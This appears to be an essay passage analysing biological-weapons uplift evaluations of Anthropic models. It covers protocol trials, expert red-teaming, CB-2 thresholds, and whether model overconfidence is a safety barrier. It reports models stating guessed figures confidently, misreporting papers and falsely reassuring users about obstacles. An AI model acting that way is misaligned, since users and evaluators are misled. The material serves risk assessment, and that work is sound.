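| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six people in the same trial who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants wrote protocols with at least four.

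The model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Its extra tools may explain some of that, but the result also suggests that the biologists weren't catching many of its mistakes.

A protocol can earn many points on a rubric and still be certain to fail. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports average scores on the full rubric ranging from 27% for people with only the internet to 68% for the model working alone. A tester who looked only at the 68% could easily miss the four fatal errors in the model's work.

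The average number of critical failures can also be misleading, because a single one is enough to ruin the procedure. As a rough illustration, suppose the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely. A protocol from a group that averaged 6.6 failures would have a 0.03% chance of containing none. At an average of 4.3, the chance would be 0.7%, about 27 times higher, and at Anthropic's bar of 1.8 it would be 15%. These percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because real mistakes tend to cluster, and someone who misunderstands one step will probably get related steps wrong. They do show that a modest fall in the average can mean a large rise in the chance of a protocol with no critical failures.

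The count also mixes different kinds of error. A critical failure might be a figure the model made up, a step the participant forgot or a bad choice between two published methods. And the count doesn't measure how soon anyone would notice the mistake in a laboratory, which largely determines how much time it would waste. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

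With such small groups, differences can easily be noise. People using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.6 users had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four.

Mythos Preview's results on Anthropic's automated tests were more worrying. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where the bar for notable ability was 0.80. It got 57% on questions about virology images, while experts averaged 22%.

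Automated scoring can make both kinds of grading error. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the automatic scoring for a DNA design test may fail some valid designs and pass others that would not work biologically. These errors would put d below 1 and e above zero in the formula. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards.

### What expert testers noticed

In *red teaming*, people play an attacker to find out what a model would do for them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and nobody gave it a 4.

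The experts complained that the model stated speculative predictions with the same confidence as established steps. One said it had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure. In a separate trial with ten biologists, graders found that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

Several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them suggested that it may only have seemed more helpful there because people miss errors outside their own field. If so, e depends on who grades the answers, and a virologist may rate the model's engineering advice too generously.

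Mythos 5.1 still had similar problems in September. The red teamers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also tended to reassure users that practical obstacles wouldn't matter, then readily revised its plan when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while others kept working from them.

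Mythos 5.1 almost never made up references, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. The models in the HalluHard tests showed a similar pattern. Catching these errors takes someone who knows the literature.

This evidence is more descriptive than the earlier count of critical failures, which the Mythos 5.1 card doesn't repeat. It also comes from few people. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings the card describes, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. With a panel that small, one different member could easily have changed the verdict.

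Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and computer security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's main biological findings. Teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans in two subjects, and no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the card, the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the importance of technical details.

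Yet graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The same estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. A model can evidently become much more helpful while its judgement stays poor.

### Overconfidence as evidence of safety

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause far greater harm. The company conservatively treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 and protects them accordingly, so preventing misuse doesn't depend solely on the models making mistakes.

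The mistakes do help determine whether a model has reached CB-2. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. The model rarely had new ideas, its strategic judgement was poor, it sometimes misrepresented the literature, and it gave estimates without indicating how uncertain they were. Three weeks later, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 below the threshold, partly because that model had not improved on several of these weaknesses (*System Card*, 2026).

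There is a reasonable case for counting overconfidence this way, and it has become stronger since Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2. In April, CB-2 meant significantly helping groups such as moderately resourced expert teams. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this would already cover Mythos Preview and many other models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for new weapons. The test in the September card is whether a model could replace the few specialists whose expertise is the main barrier. A team still needs a specialist if only a specialist can spot the model's mistakes.

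One of Anthropic's own exercises weakens that argument. Biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, partly because they noticed technical details that the model missed. But graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise was small and defensive, so it can't show how a weapons project would go, but it suggests that errors only a specialist would notice don't always matter much.

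Anthropic reports that better prompts and better software around the model partly remedy these weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remain. It suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version its red teamers used, which slightly lowers its confidence in the assessment.

Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the latest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but objects to the method. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he doubts that these tests would catch the change in advance. He also wants Anthropic to specify what result would have triggered the threshold.

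The April card did give one such figure. Anthropic would have treated the red teaming as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given the model a 4. This test is clearer than a list of weaknesses because outsiders can check it. It still relies on the experts recognising bad answers, and it has no rule for a model that gives mediocre advice but flags the uncertain parts.

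Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, warn more generally that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they use inadequate benchmarks and assume that weapons work depends on practical skills no text can teach. Relying on a model's poor calibration as a safeguard could also create false security, because it treats a current difficulty as a lasting barrier.

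### If calibration improves

A better-calibrated model could be much more useful to a malicious user without knowing any new facts. Suppose Mythos Preview had warned participants about its doubtful steps, and they had used the warnings to find and correct three-fifths of the critical failures. The average number of critical failures would have fallen from 4.3 to about 1.7, just inside the range that Anthropic considers notable. The procedure was already published, so participants could have looked up the right details, but many had no sign of which details to check.

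This calculation is optimistic from the user's point of view. A model that also flagged many correct steps would waste the user's time, and some participants might have failed to correct a step even after a warning. A warning is also of little help to someone who has nowhere to look up the answer.

Still, developers are trying to improve calibration for their ordinary users. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, usually guessed when it didn't know the answer, but Gemini 4 Argon rarely did. Abstaining on short factual questions is easier than judging which parts of a long protocol are doubtful, so Argon might not be as reliable in laboratory work. But a developer can't safely assume that the next model will be as overconfident as the last.

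In the earlier example, a model that abstained instead of guessing appeared to pass half as many questions, even though it knew just as much. Automated risk scores could therefore fall even as the model became more helpful to people willing to fill in the missing details themselves.

Developers could test for this in advance. They could take a model's plan for a harmless but difficult project, have experts mark the unreliable steps, and give the plan to novices with and without the marks. If the novices could repair the marked version, the model's overconfidence would have been the main thing holding them back, and developers would need to replace any safety case that relied on it before the next release. If they couldn't, the missing knowledge would be the stronger barrier.
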